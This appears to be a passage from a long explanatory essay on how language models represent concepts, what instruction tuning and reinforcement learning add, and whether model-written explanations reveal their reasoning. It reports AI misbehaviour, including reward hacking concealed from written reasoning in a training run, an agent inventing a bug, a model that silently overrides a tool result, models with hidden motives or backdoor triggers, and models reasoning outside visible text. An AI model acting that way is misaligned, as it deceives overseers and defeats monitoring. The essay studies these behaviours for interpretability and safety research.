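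They then tested the model without interrupting it. In 27 cases, an agent had failed to find a software bug and invented one, and the model had to write a progress report. In another 100, the model's instructions contained a hidden directive to mislead the user. Higher scores mean more dishonesty. The last two columns show the results after the researchers removed the directions for words about ethics and reflection that had become more active.

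| Test | Before training | After training | Before training, words removed | After training, words removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented bugs | 0.25 | 0.07 | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Hidden directives | 0.38 | 0.05 | 0.48 | 0.23 |

Training made the model more honest in both tests. In the first, removing the words reversed nearly all of the improvement. In the second, removing them made both the original and the trained model less honest, but the gap between the two shrank only from 0.33 to 0.25, so most of that improvement must have depended on something other than the words.

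### Outside checks

Neel Nanda, who leads the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind, reviewed the study in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026). He finds the evidence for some kind of internal working memory compelling. He considers the training experiment weaker support for the theory, because other accounts of how language models work could have motivated it equally well.

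Nanda, Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia also repeated parts of the study on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model. They consider the core claims replicated, but the results were mixed. Swapping what the model was about to report had a weak effect in the expected direction. Tests with several languages worked, but the poetry and arithmetic tests failed. Nanda thinks these failures could be due to mistakes in the replication or to Qwen being a weaker model.

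On questions with a hidden middle step, swapping the answer always worked better than swapping the step. Nanda suspects that the questions were too easy and that the representations of pairs such as France and Paris were too closely related. So the replication supports using the lens to read another company's model, but adds little evidence about chains of hidden steps.

He also questions the idea that models work internally in English. When Claude had to give the opposite of "small" in Chinese, the lens showed "big" in English, and replacing it with "long" changed the answer to the Chinese word for "long". But words with the same meaning probably have similar directions in both languages, and English words may rank higher simply because they are more common.

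The main limitation of the lens is that it can only find concepts with a single token. "Prompt injection", an attack that hides instructions in text a model reads, appears as two separate words. A model that splits numbers into digits has no token for twenty-two, although it may well represent that number internally. The lens also doesn't show how concepts fit together. It could show that "spider", "legs" and "eight" are all active, but not which belongs to which.

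Qwen's vocabulary includes some whole Chinese phrases as single tokens, which hints at what the lens misses in other models. On ambiguous sentences and puns, the lens showed phrases meaning "what does it mean". When Nanda's group suppressed the directions for these phrases, the model became less likely to identify a pun or continue a rhyme. These results are preliminary, but Nanda suspects that English models have the same internal state and that the lens can't show it because no single token stands for it.

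### A format made of words, or a lens that finds only words?

Gurnee and colleagues consider two explanations for why the working memory they found is so closely tied to words. A language model can act only by producing tokens, and most of its input is tokens too, so it may be efficient to hold intermediate results in a format close to tokens. Alternatively, the model's working memory may contain much more, and the lens detects only the part linked to words.

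The experiment that split each hidden step into two parts favors the first explanation, since the part outside the J-space had little effect of its own. But the hidden steps were concepts with names, such as China, and the model answered in words. A half-formed spatial plan or an unnamed mathematical idea could behave differently. If the first explanation is right, models that generate images should develop a visual part of their working memory, and researchers could check whether they do.

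Even if the first explanation is right, the format is not English in the ordinary sense. The lens finds a changing set of concepts with no word order or grammar, and the model can write grammatical text with much of that set removed.

It also would not follow that the model needed human language. If the developer had trained Claude on text in a secret code that replaced each token with another, one to one, Claude could have the same skill. The lens's rankings could also be the same, except that "Spanish" might appear as "dax", and the swaps would work equally well. The experiments show a link to the model's own output vocabulary, whatever symbols it uses.

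Human language may still have shaped which concepts the model can use easily. The model has a separate direction for "spider" partly because people found spiders worth naming, and the coded network would learn the same category under another label. This fits Lupyan and colleagues' view of vocabulary as a stock of ready-made abstractions, but a model trained on something else might develop equally useful ones.

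### Reasoning without language in people

Researchers can test whether human reasoning depends on the brain's language system. Fedorenko and colleagues describe a network of areas, mostly in the left hemisphere, that responds to speech, writing and signing. Brain scans show little activity in this network while people do mathematics, solve logic problems, read computer code or think about what someone else believes. Some people with severe aphasia, a loss of language after brain damage, can still do arithmetic, make plans and reason about causes. Conversely, some genetic disorders impair reasoning but leave language close to typical.

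Fedorenko and colleagues also argue that languages have the features of a good communication system. In many languages, for example, speakers tend to keep related words close together, which makes sentences easier to produce and understand. Words are often ambiguous, which would be odd in a medium for private thought but is efficient between people who can rely on context. They accept that some of these features could have other causes.

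This evidence had not covered formal logic, where reasoning looks most like a sequence of sentences. Kean, Fung and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence from formal logical reasoning*, tested it with three kinds of puzzle. In one, people saw a list of numbers change, such as 5, 7 becoming 7, 5, 7, and had to work out the rule. In another, they judged whether a conclusion followed from two statements. In the third, they looked for patterns in geometric shapes.

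The researchers scanned healthy adults and compared a harder version of a reasoning task with an easier one. For reference, they also compared reading sentences with reading made-up words.

| Comparison | Extra response in the language areas | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences and made-up words | 1.55 | below 0.0001 |
| Working out a number rule and applying a known one | 0.26 | 0.02 |
| Hard and easy deductions | −0.04 | 0.71 |
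| Hard and easy shape patterns | 0.15 | 0.12 |

Only the number rules produced a statistically reliable effect, about a sixth as large as the effect of reading sentences. The scan can't show whether people needed that activity to solve the puzzles or were, for example, just talking to themselves.

The patients S.A. and G.S. have severe aphasia and perform at or near chance on tests of grammar. They have trouble telling who splashed whom in a sentence like "The diver splashed the dolphin". Yet S.A. worked out 19 of 25 number rules and G.S. 39 of 40, scores similar to those of people without aphasia. They solved 25 and 26 of the 30 shape puzzles, well above average for their ages.

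There were only two patients because such severe aphasia is rare, but even one clear case counts against the claim that logical reasoning always requires language. Fedorenko is a senior author of both papers, so they aren't independent.

### Language as a way to learn to think

Both patients had used language for decades before they lost it. Their results show that an adult can reason without much language, but not that someone could have learned to reason that way without it. Kean and colleagues say that their study doesn't address how people acquire logical concepts.

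Words probably help with learning. People learn new categories faster when the categories have labels, and number words help them keep track of exact quantities. Fedorenko and colleagues describe studies in which children solved problems about relative size more easily after the experimenters called the larger object "daddy" and the smaller one "baby". Teaching children or other primates a word or symbol for "same" can also help them compare relationships.

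Fedorenko and colleagues reply that the benefit may come from symbols of any kind. The numeral "9" compresses nine objects as well as the word "nine" does, and doing mathematics with such symbols doesn't engage the brain's language areas. They also note that deaf children who spend years with little or no access to language, because nobody around them signs, can still learn mathematics, reason about relationships and build causal explanations. But some of their reasoning develops late, and the lack of language harms many other aspects of their thinking, partly because it cuts them off from what other people know.

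This is strong evidence that complex thought doesn't require language, but language may still be a source of knowledge and useful concepts. Watumull goes further in *Language Is a “Quite Useless” Tool*, arguing that language creates thoughts, mainly for communicating with oneself. The argument is based on linguistic theory and the philosophy of art, so it doesn't explain how the patients solved their puzzles.

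Other critics point out that people with worse aphasia often do worse on other mental tasks, and that having to talk can interfere with tasks that involve no words. Kean and colleagues answer that a stroke often damages neighboring areas as well, and that many of the talking tasks occupy the areas for speech sounds instead of those for grammar and meaning. They accept that language areas might contribute briefly in ways a brain scan would miss.

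### Why a model's route differs

The human evidence shows that complex reasoning is possible without an intact language system, so reasoning does not inherently require language. But it can't show which format a particular neural network uses. A baby inherits a brain with systems for perception and action, and learns from sight, touch and movement before it learns to talk. A text-only language model starts with random weights and gets all its information about things like spiders from text, so its concepts are probably less independent of words than a person's.

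The experiments on Claude also match only half of the human pattern. Removing the J-space left fluent language largely intact while multi-hop reasoning collapsed, which resembles people whose language is better preserved than their reasoning. The counterpart of aphasia would be a model that loses language but can still reason about problems given and answered in another form. The experiments don't test this, because the model always has to read a prompt and write an answer.

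The distinction between learning a skill and using it also applies here. A model might keep its intermediate results in a format tied to words only because it has to answer in words, even if it could have learned the same skill from other data. Researchers can see which format a trained model uses by looking inside it, but to find out where the skill came from, they have to change the training data.

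## Does instruction tuning add skills or only make existing ones usable?

To turn a pretrained model into an assistant, developers train it further on requests paired with good responses, a step called instruction tuning. If its scores then jump, either the model has gained a skill or people can now use one it already had.

Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, gave the same word problem to a Llama 2 model before and after tuning. The model had to find the total cost of 3 dozen donuts at $68 a dozen, 2 dozen mini cupcakes at $80 a dozen and 6 dozen mini cheesecakes at $55 a dozen. The pretrained model continued the text as if it were a page in a workbook, with the heading "Solution". It added 68, 80 and 55 to get $203, then wrote an explanation and some hints. The tuned model wrote that it would first work out the cost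 of each kind of pastry, got $204, $160 and $330, and gave the correct total of $694.

The first answer doesn't show whether the pretrained model could multiply, because it contains no attempt at multiplication.

### A thousand examples

*LIMA* (Zhou, Liu et al., 2023) proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that a model's "knowledge and capabilities are learnt almost entirely during pretraining" and that tuning only teaches it which format to use with people. If so, a few examples should be enough to tune a model.

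"LIMA: Less Is More for Alignment" tuned a Llama model with 65 billion parameters on 1,000 carefully chosen examples, about 750,000 tokens. Most came from websites such as Stack Exchange and wikiHow, and the researchers wrote 200 themselves. On 300 test requests, crowd workers rated the model's response at least as good as GPT-4's 43% of the time. They also tended to prefer its responses to those of the same Llama model tuned on 52,000 examples. A thousand examples can't cover much of what people ask about, so the model must have drawn on its pretraining for most of what it wrote.

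However, the crowd workers were comparing open-ended replies, in which style counts for a lot. In *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024) used tasks with checkable answers and found that accuracy kept rising as they added tuning examples, roughly following a power law, P ∝ D^(1/b), where P is accuracy, D is the number of examples and b is a constant. On school mathematics, the models had learned the format after about 100 examples, but they kept making fewer reasoning and arithmetic mistakes up to the full 7,500 examples.

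They also tuned one copy of an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on Zhou and colleagues' 1,000 examples and another on 1,000 school math problems. The first copy solved 14.7% of GSM8K problems and the second 46.5%. Yet GPT-4o preferred the first copy's answers 84.4% of the time. Preference ratings like those in the original study are therefore poor evidence about reasoning.

The steady rise in accuracy doesn't prove that tuning teaches new skills either. More examples could also help a model use an existing skill more reliably, for instance by always multiplying before it adds. To settle this, researchers needed a way to measure how much tuning adds.

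### Measuring a task by the length of a program

Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, proposed such a measure. They define the complexity of a task T at a score δ as the length in bits of the shortest program P that reaches that score:

C(T, δ) = smallest length of P such that score(P) ≥ δ

They then let the program use a pretrained model's weights, θ, without counting them toward its length. This gives a second complexity, C(T, δ | θ), and the difference between the two is the information the model contains about the task:

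I(T, δ; θ) = C(T, δ) − C(T, δ | θ)

In these terms, the superficial alignment hypothesis claims that many useful tasks need a very long program without the model but only a short one with it.

A 4,000-bit program can hold about 500 characters of plain text. That is enough to tell a model to work in steps and perhaps to show it an example, but far too little to explain English, arithmetic and how to turn a word problem into a calculation. If such a program is enough to make a model good at word problems, the weights probably already contained nearly everything else the task requires.

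No general method can find the shortest program, so Vergara-Browne and colleagues built short ones in three ways:

- The program contains a prompt, with examples and sometimes an explanation of the task.
- The program contains training examples and fine-tunes the model on them before it answers.
- The program contains an adapter, a small set of extra weights that change how the model processes its input.

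The first two kinds use the model's own predictions to compress the text they store. A token to which the model gives probability p takes about −log₂ p bits, so a token with probability 1/2 takes one bit and one with probability 1/1,024 takes ten. Text that the model already predicts well therefore takes few bits. Standard Python libraries don't count toward the length.

The experiments tested SmolLM3 (3 billion parameters) and two Olmo 3 models (7 and 32 billion) on school mathematics, English-to-French translation, and following instructions. Without adaptation, the three models solved between 2.6% and 29.6% of GSM8K, the mathematics test. Adapting the largest model with a program of 4,358 bits, about half a kilobyte, raised its score to 72.2%, and a program of about 150 kilobytes raised it to 78.4%. For the 7-billion-parameter model, 3,992 bits raised the translation score from 22.6 to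 34.4 on BLEU, which measures overlap with human translations. Following instructions took larger programs, and the models reached their best scores at slightly over 1.25 megabytes.

### What a short program proves

A short program that works proves that the task is simple once the model is available. Failing to find one doesn't prove the opposite, because a short program may exist that nobody has found. For example, SmolLM3's score on GSM8K kept improving until the program reached about 6.2 gigabytes, but this doesn't show that the model lacked the skill.

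The inference also depends on the task being complex without the model, and Vergara-Browne and colleagues could not measure that complexity. But when they applied the same methods to a 7-billion-parameter Olmo network with random weights, it never scored above 1.1% on GSM8K, while the pretrained version reached 67.6%. So these programs don't contain the skill by themselves.

A deeper problem is that the measure counts a program's length but not how long it runs. A short program can hold the rules of chess and AlphaZero's training procedure, and it produces superhuman play if it runs long enough. By this measure, chess is a simple task and a trained chess network contains little information about it. A short program can therefore create a skill if it does enough computation. This is not a serious problem for the half-kilobyte programs, which contain only a prompt or a little training data,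 but it is for reinforcement learning, which may need little more than a set of problems, a way to check the answers and a lot of computing time.

Tuning also raised the best scores. No program the researchers tried got the pretrained SmolLM3 above 58.4% on GSM8K, but the post-trained version reached 82.8%. The half-kilobyte result is strong evidence that most of the skill needed for a moderately good score comes from pretraining. But the post-training data included practice problems for this benchmark, so some of the 24-point difference may be skill that the model gained from them.

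### Changing only the choice of words

Chen and colleagues isolated the superficial part of tuning by freezing every layer of a pretrained Llama 2 model except the output table, then training changes to that table to match the tuned model's predictions. The new table could change which words the model was likely to produce, but not how the layers below combined information.

| Model and test | Pretrained | New output table only | Fully tuned |
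|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters, school mathematics | 3.7% | 14.0% | 23.0% |
| 13 billion, school mathematics | 6.6% | 22.6% | 32.4% |
| 7 billion, truthful and informative answers | 34% | 66% | 68% |
| 13 billion, truthful and informative answers | 23% | 55% | 71% |

On average, the new table recovered 58% of the gain in mathematics and 78% of the gain in truthfulness. It also made the models as safe as the fully tuned ones on tests of toxic and harmful requests. On the bakery problem, the model with the new table set out the steps as the tuned model did and got all three costs right, but it added them up incorrectly, to $894.

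Chen and colleagues attribute the remaining gap to better reasoning in the fully tuned model, but Vergara-Browne and colleagues see no reason to count only changes to the output table as superficial. They found that training this table gives neither short programs nor high scores. A short prompt can affect every layer and still add very little information. So the 42% of the math gain that training the table did not reproduce may include skills the pretrained model already had.

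### When a missing format looks like a missing skill

Experiments with fully synthetic corpora, which are written by language models, show how a model can score zero on a test because it doesn't answer in the required form. *It's All Training* recounts that Phi-1.5 learned mostly from synthetic textbooks and matched much larger models on benchmarks. The training data for later Phi models again included selected web text, because relying on a single kind of generated document had made the data too uniform.

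The newer corpus, called SYNTH, has almost 80 billion tokens and a wider range of tasks. Much of it is questions, reasoning and answers based on Wikipedia articles, so a model learns to respond to requests while it learns facts. A fifth of the questions in the main set call for a refusal, a correction or an uncertain answer. A network with about 600 million parameters could answer questions after training on SYNTH alone, with no instruction tuning.

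For comparison, the researchers trained two identical networks on ordinary documents, one on Wikipedia and the other on educational PDFs. Neither produced any valid answers to multiple-choice questions. They then tuned both networks on conversations and practice questions, which added only about 0.2% to the computation. Both could now take the tests but still trailed the SYNTH network by 16 to 17 percentage points on multiple-choice questions and 11 to 14 on open-ended ones.

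The scores from before this tuning did not measure what the two networks had learned. The remaining gap partly reflects the SYNTH network's practice at answering questions throughout its training, not only a difference in skill. Tuning did not supply everything the networks lacked. On MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, both still scored about 25%, which is what guessing among four options would give.

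Removing the reasoning steps from SYNTH left multiple-choice accuracy almost unchanged but lowered accuracy on open-ended questions from 24.3% to 22.0%. Those steps use a compact symbolic notation, so text that few people would write can still be useful for training.

#### Questions that hide what small models know

The test format can also distort comparisons between models that do give valid answers. In *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, Hu and Frank (2024) tested 13 pretrained models, with 1 to 70 billion parameters, in easier and harder formats. For example, the easier test of word prediction measured the probability that a model gave to the last word of a passage. The harder one put the passage inside a question about which word was most likely to come next, so the model also had to understand the question.

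They tested grammar either by comparing the probabilities the model gave to a correct and an incorrect sentence, as in the bracket experiments, or by asking the model which was more grammatical. The Pythia and OLMo models did little better than guessing when asked, but comparing probabilities generally gave better results. Number puzzles showed a similar difference between choosing an answer and writing one.

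The gap between formats was usually smaller in larger models. It also shrank during the training of a single model with 7 billion parameters. The trend with size was statistically significant in three of the four areas, but not for trick questions that have a tempting wrong answer.

A small model that fails a test and a large one that passes may therefore differ less in skill than their scores suggest.

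### More skill or fewer failures?

The effects of reinforcement learning are the hardest to reconcile with the superficial alignment hypothesis. Reinforcement learning made R1-Zero much better at mathematics without any examples of good reasoning. But it can only reward a correct solution after the model has produced one, so it may mainly increase how often the model succeeds on problems it could already solve occasionally.

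Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested this with pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If each attempt at a problem succeeds with probability p, then for that problem

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Suppose a test has only two problems, A and B, and training makes the model much better at A but makes it give up the approach that occasionally solved B:

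| | Chance of solving A | Chance of solving B | Average pass@1 | Average pass@128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 30% | 2% | 16% | 96% |
| After training | 90% | 0% | 45% | 50% |

The trained model is much more useful to someone who wants one answer, but the original can solve more problems if it has enough attempts.

Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, programming and problems with images. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the originals overtook them with tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics problems, the original version of one 32-billion-parameter model scored about 9 points higher than the trained version at 128 attempts. The original models also gave a high probability to the solutions that the trained ones wrote, so they could already produce those solutions.

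Pass@k can be inflated when a model reaches the right number by faulty reasoning. Yue and colleagues therefore read the solutions to the 25 hardest GSM8K problems that the original model had solved. For 24 of them, at least one solution was sound. The pattern was the same on programming problems, where passing all the tests by luck is nearly impossible.

By contrast, a Qwen model tuned on solutions from DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model, did better than the original Qwen model, no matter how many attempts each was allowed. Tuning can therefore add skill when its data contain methods that the model lacks.

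### Two tokens that match reinforcement learning

If reinforcement learning mostly makes existing behavior more likely, a developer might get the same improvement without changing any weights. Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026), in *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, did this by choosing the first two tokens of a model's response and letting the model write the rest. When a pretrained Olmo 3 model's response began with a single token for a period and two line breaks, followed by "Okay", its accuracy on 500 problems from MATH rose from 42% to 78%. A version trained with reinforcement learning scored 75%. A pretrained Qwen model went from 72% to 87% when its response began with "Alright" and a comma.

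Reinforcement learning raised the probability of the same openings, from 14% to 65% for Olmo's and from 4% to 58% for Qwen's. After the first two tokens, the original and trained models made similar predictions when given the same preceding text. The opening also made Olmo's responses longer, but the extra length doesn't explain the whole gain, because some other openings produced responses twice as long and lowered accuracy.

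"Okay" worked because reasoning had often followed it in training. Late in Olmo's pretraining, its developers had included reasoning written by other models, and 83% of those texts began with "Okay". Wang and colleagues replaced the word with "chicken" throughout the data for this stage and repeated a shortened version of the training. Opening with "Chicken" gave 2.4% accuracy with the original data but 37.2% with the edited data, about the same as with "Okay".

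They did the same to an instruction, replacing "step by step" with "duck duck goose" in the training data. Afterward, "Think duck duck goose" gave 17% accuracy and "Think step by step" gave 15%. An instruction can evidently work without describing what the model should do, as long as the right kind of text followed it in training. The instruction serves as an interface, and its wording is arbitrary, as it was with the secret code.

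The result has limits. Wang and colleagues found no effective opening for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. They studied only reinforcement learning applied directly to pretrained models, and longer training with several stages may add more. Olmo's pretraining also included worked reasoning that ran to thousands of tokens, so developers now teach some of what they once taught in post-training at an earlier stage.

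### Can reinforcement learning go further?

Several newer experiments suggest that reinforcement learning can do more than make a model's existing solutions more common. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026) pretrained a 1-billion-parameter model and applied reinforcement learning at different points along the way. Reinforcement learning after only 4 billion tokens of pretraining raised accuracy on GSM8K from about 2% to 18% in the runs that worked. It also raised the share of problems the model solved within 32 attempts. That share fell only when the researchers tuned the model on written solutions before reinforcement learning, and they conclude that this tuning causes the drop.

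This can't be the whole explanation, because Yue and colleagues also applied reinforcement learning directly to pretrained models in their mathematics experiments. Thirty-two attempts may also be too few to reveal the problem, since some of the original models in that study needed hundreds of attempts to catch up with the versions trained by reinforcement learning.

The training objective may matter too. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a non-standard objective and, in most of its tests, improves on the original model even with very many attempts. In one comparison, the trained model solved three problems that neither the original nor a conventionally trained version could. Agents that work over many steps show larger gains. In *KARL* (2026), an agent's best score in two attempts after training was higher than its best in sixteen before training.

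A model can also gain by combining skills it already has. *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (2026) finds that reinforcement learning makes a model much better at applying several simple operations in sequence to strings of characters. In mathematics, however, *OMEGA* (2025) finds that models that had mastered two skills separately usually failed on problems that required both, and that accuracy stayed near zero on most problems that called for a new strategy.

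In *Select and Improve*, Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) controlled which strategies a model knew before reinforcement learning. Their problems use arithmetic with unfamiliar symbols for the numbers. Some give a starting number and ask for the result of several operations, and others give the result and ask for the starting number. A model can work forward through the operations or backward from the end. The researchers taught copies of a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model one strategy or both on short problems, then used reinforcement learning on longer ones. Accuracy leveled off at about 60% for copies that knew only the forward strategy and 50% for those that knew only the backward one. Copies that knew both reached at least 95%, mostly by learning which strategy suited which problem. They also carried out the steps more accurately, but no copy invented a strategy it hadn't seen.

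These models are small, and leading developers now use far more reinforcement learning than these experiments did. AlphaZero shows that a system can discover strategies through reinforcement learning without human examples, at least in board games. In the language-model experiments, reinforcement learning worked best when the model could already produce behavior worth rewarding, which it had learned mostly by predicting text.

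## Does a model that uses our language become easier to understand?

AlphaZero can't explain its moves, but a language model will explain almost anything it does if someone asks. So even if human text added nothing to a model's skill, it might make the model easier to understand. The argument runs as follows:

1. The model takes in and produces human language.
2. What it writes about its work matches how it did the work.
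3. The important steps in between pass through words.
4. So people can learn how the model works by reading what it writes.

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano made a version of this argument in 2023 for agents built from steps that people can read. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) argue in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that systems that "think" in human language give people a unique opportunity to notice an intention to misbehave. But they expect some misbehavior to go unnoticed and warn that the opportunity may not last.

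Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025), in *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*, propose long conversations in which the model keeps track of what a person knows and adapts its explanations of itself accordingly. A chess system that could talk might notice that a player understands sacrifices but not complex positional play, then set suitable puzzles. They concede that this approach depends on a cooperative model and may miss important behavior, so they prefer other methods where the stakes are high and the model might deceive. As one remedy, they suggest altering the model's internals during the conversation, much as neurosurgeons operate on patients who are awake and talking, and checking its explanations against the effects.

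An account of how a model works can be readable without being truthful or complete. Suppose a bank writes that it refused a loan because the applicant's income was too low. Anyone can read the letter, but it is false if the bank never looked at the income, and incomplete if the applicant's address also counted. Training on human text makes a model's account readable, but for the model to be easier to understand, the account must also be truthful and reasonably complete.

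### How Claude adds two numbers

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One group of features estimates the sum, while another works like a lookup table for the last digit. For example, one feature responds to a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9, and promotes answers ending in 5. If the estimate is between 88 and 97 and the last digit is 5, the answer has to be 95. The lookup feature also responds when the model works out a year in a citation or a value in a spreadsheet.

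When the researchers asked Claude how it got 95, it described the method schools teach: add 6 and 9, carry the 1, then add the tens. That method is correct, but it isn't the one the researchers found inside the model.

The model probably learned to add and to explain addition separately. Human text is full of explanations of how to carry a digit, so the model can produce one. But nobody writes down how a transformer should add in a single pass, so training had to produce a method that suited the network. If so, learning from people's explanations can make a model's account of itself less accurate, because the model can repeat a human explanation instead of describing its own method.

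One sum shows that such accounts can be wrong, but it doesn't show how often they are. Claude also gave this explanation after the answer. If it had written out the carrying first, that text could have been part of the calculation, though a reader still couldn't assume that every step mattered. Anthropic asks whether step-by-step reasoning can be a plausible argument for a conclusion the model had already reached, and the studies of deleted and altered steps suggest that it sometimes is.

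### Shortcuts that went unmentioned

Models in reinforcement learning sometimes find ways to earn a reward without doing the task properly, such as writing code that passes the tests but doesn't solve the problem. This is called reward hacking. In one small training run at Google, a penalty for such shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes what happened, in a passage that Cheng (2026) quotes in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*:

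| Measure | Change during training |
|---|---|
| Words about reward hacking in the reasoning | Down 61% |
| Signs of reward hacking in the solutions | Up 26% |
| Share of reward hacks that the model didn't mention | From 11.2% to 36.4% |

The model kept taking shortcuts, and signs of them rose by 26%. If the number of shortcuts rose by the same proportion, every 100 at the start became 126 by the end. Unmentioned shortcuts would have risen from about 11 to 46, while mentioned shortcuts would have fallen only from 89 to 80.

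In a comparable run where the reasoning was no longer an input to the penalty, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the change. This was a small run and not part of training any production model.

The result counts against the idea that a model has to put important steps into words to carry them out. Taking a shortcut is among the most important steps for a reader to know about, and the model learned to leave shortcuts out of its written reasoning while still taking them, though everything it did write may have been true. But before the penalty had much effect, the model mentioned almost nine in ten of its shortcuts, so its reasoning was fairly complete on this point when nothing discouraged it from mentioning them.

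How much of its reasoning a model can leave unwritten probably depends on the length of the task. A decision to cheat on a test may take so little computation that it fits into the passes the network makes anyway. For longer tasks, such as a long proof, models still depend on written reasoning.

However, that limit is moving. *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (Constantin, 2026) reports that safety researchers think OpenAI's Astra does less of its reasoning in visible text. OpenAI's chief scientist co-authored a 2025 paper that asked developers to report such changes. If models keep getting better at unwritten reasoning, their text will become a less complete record of how they reason, even if it stays readable.

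### Translating activations into English

If a model doesn't write down a step, researchers can still look for it in the activations. The Jacobian lens finds single words there. A natural language autoencoder goes further and turns an activation into several sentences. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, built these tools at Anthropic from two modified copies of the model they wanted to study:

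1. The verbalizer receives an activation h, in the place where a word's embedding would normally go, and writes an explanation of up to about 500 tokens.
2. The reconstructor receives only the explanation and produces ĥ, its guess at the original activation.
3. Training rewards the verbalizer for explanations that lead to a good guess, and trains the reconstructor to guess better.

The researchers measure success by the share of variation that the reconstruction explains:

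score = 1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

Here h̄ is the average activation. A reconstructor that always output h̄ would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. The tools for three Claude models reached scores between 0.6 and 0.8.

#### What the explanations revealed

Claude Opus 4.6 was completing a couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". Before Claude started the second line, the verbalizer's explanation already mentioned a rabbit. The researchers edited the explanation, changing the rabbit to a mouse and the carrots to cheese, and ran both versions through the reconstructor. They then added the difference between the two results to Claude's activation. When they made this change large enough, Claude stopped rhyming with "rabbit" and usually ended the line with "mouse" or "house". The method worked only about half the time, and some of the lines were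 odd, but it shows that the explanation had captured something Claude used.

In another test, researchers gave Claude a sum to do with a calculation tool they had rigged to return 492 instead of the correct answer, 491. Claude reported 491 without mentioning the conflict or saying where its answer came from. The explanations suggested that it had worked out 491 before the tool returned its result, and a separate method for tracing causes inside the network supported this.

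The tool also helped explain why an early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. The tool's explanations mentioned that language well before Claude began to use it, often before anything in the conversation suggested it. This led the researchers to training examples in which someone had translated the question into English but left the answer in the original language.

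For a harder test, researchers trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 to have a hidden motive of exploiting known flaws in the model that scored its answers. An AI auditor had to discover the motive without seeing the training data. According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), the auditor succeeded 12% to 15% of the time with the new tool and less than 3% of the time without it, even when it had other tools for looking inside the model.

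#### False explanations

The explanations often contain false statements. One explanation, for a passage about Korean history, named a chronicle that the passage didn't mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that statements about the general theme were right more often than specific details, and that a statement was more likely to be true if it kept appearing at neighboring positions in the text. They therefore read the explanations for themes and confirm anything important by another method. But these checks cover only statements about the text the model was reading, since nobody can look up whether a statement about the model's reasoning is true.

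Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, object that a good reconstruction shows only that the text identifies the activation. Suppose the verbalizer wrote about whales whenever the activation concerned tax law. The reconstructor could learn this pairing and rebuild the activation perfectly, but every reader would think the activation concerned whales.

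Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for hidden codes by paraphrasing the explanations, shuffling their parts and translating them into French. The reconstructions got only slightly worse, so the exact wording doesn't carry much hidden information. This test wouldn't catch the whale problem, though, because an explanation about whales is still about whales after it is reworded or translated. Better evidence against that problem comes from tests in which the researchers knew what information an activation should contain, such as a user's occupation. The explanations conveyed that information better as training went on. Gross mislabeling therefore seems unlikely, but subtler errors could easily remain.

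The score also applies to a whole explanation, while each statement in it is true or false separately. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) examines this gap. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that deleting a true statement damaged the reconstruction more, on average, than deleting a false one, but the difference was too noisy to tell which statements in a given explanation were true.

More training doesn't reliably fix this. In the Claude experiments, the rate of false statements stayed about the same and the writing got worse. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) found that long training can make the tool worse at some auditing tasks, although changes such as reading several layers and positions together reduced false statements. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues,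 2026) changed what the verbalizer is rewarded for. Its reconstructor models the range of activations that would fit an explanation instead of making one guess. On three families of open models, this kept the explanations as useful as before and slowed the growth of false statements and bad writing.

Even a truthful explanation would be incomplete, because it describes what the network represents at one point, not the procedure that produced it. For example, the lookup table for last digits lies in how parts of the network connect, so a description of one activation could miss it entirely. The model may also be unable to put some information into words. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues mention models with a planted trigger for bad behavior, which may be unable to describe the trigger even when other methods can detect it.

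### Could this work for a model without language?

The verbalizer and the reconstructor can use English from the start because they are copies of a language model, but that alone was not enough to keep them using it. In early experiments, some pairs drifted into garbled text while their reconstruction scores kept rising. The score did not favor English over a private code that both networks could use. Copies of the Diplomacy agent DORA developed private conventions for much the same reason.

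Fraser-Taliente and colleagues solved this by first training both networks on summaries of ordinary text. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the summaries, guessing what a language model would be processing at that point in the text. This brought the score to between 0.3 and 0.4 before the main training began. A penalty then limited how far the verbalizer drifted from its starting point. So the English in these explanations comes from human text through both the copied model and the summaries.

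A copy of Evo2 couldn't do this, since it can write only DNA letters. A developer could instead train a separate language model to read Evo2's activations, but would need examples that pair activations with English descriptions. For chess, a program could describe the pieces and threats on the board. For DNA, databases already label known genes. The language model would then start with concepts people already have. Any new ones would have to emerge in later training, when the text might become garbled or misleading. None of these studies tried this approach, so it isn't clear how well it would work.

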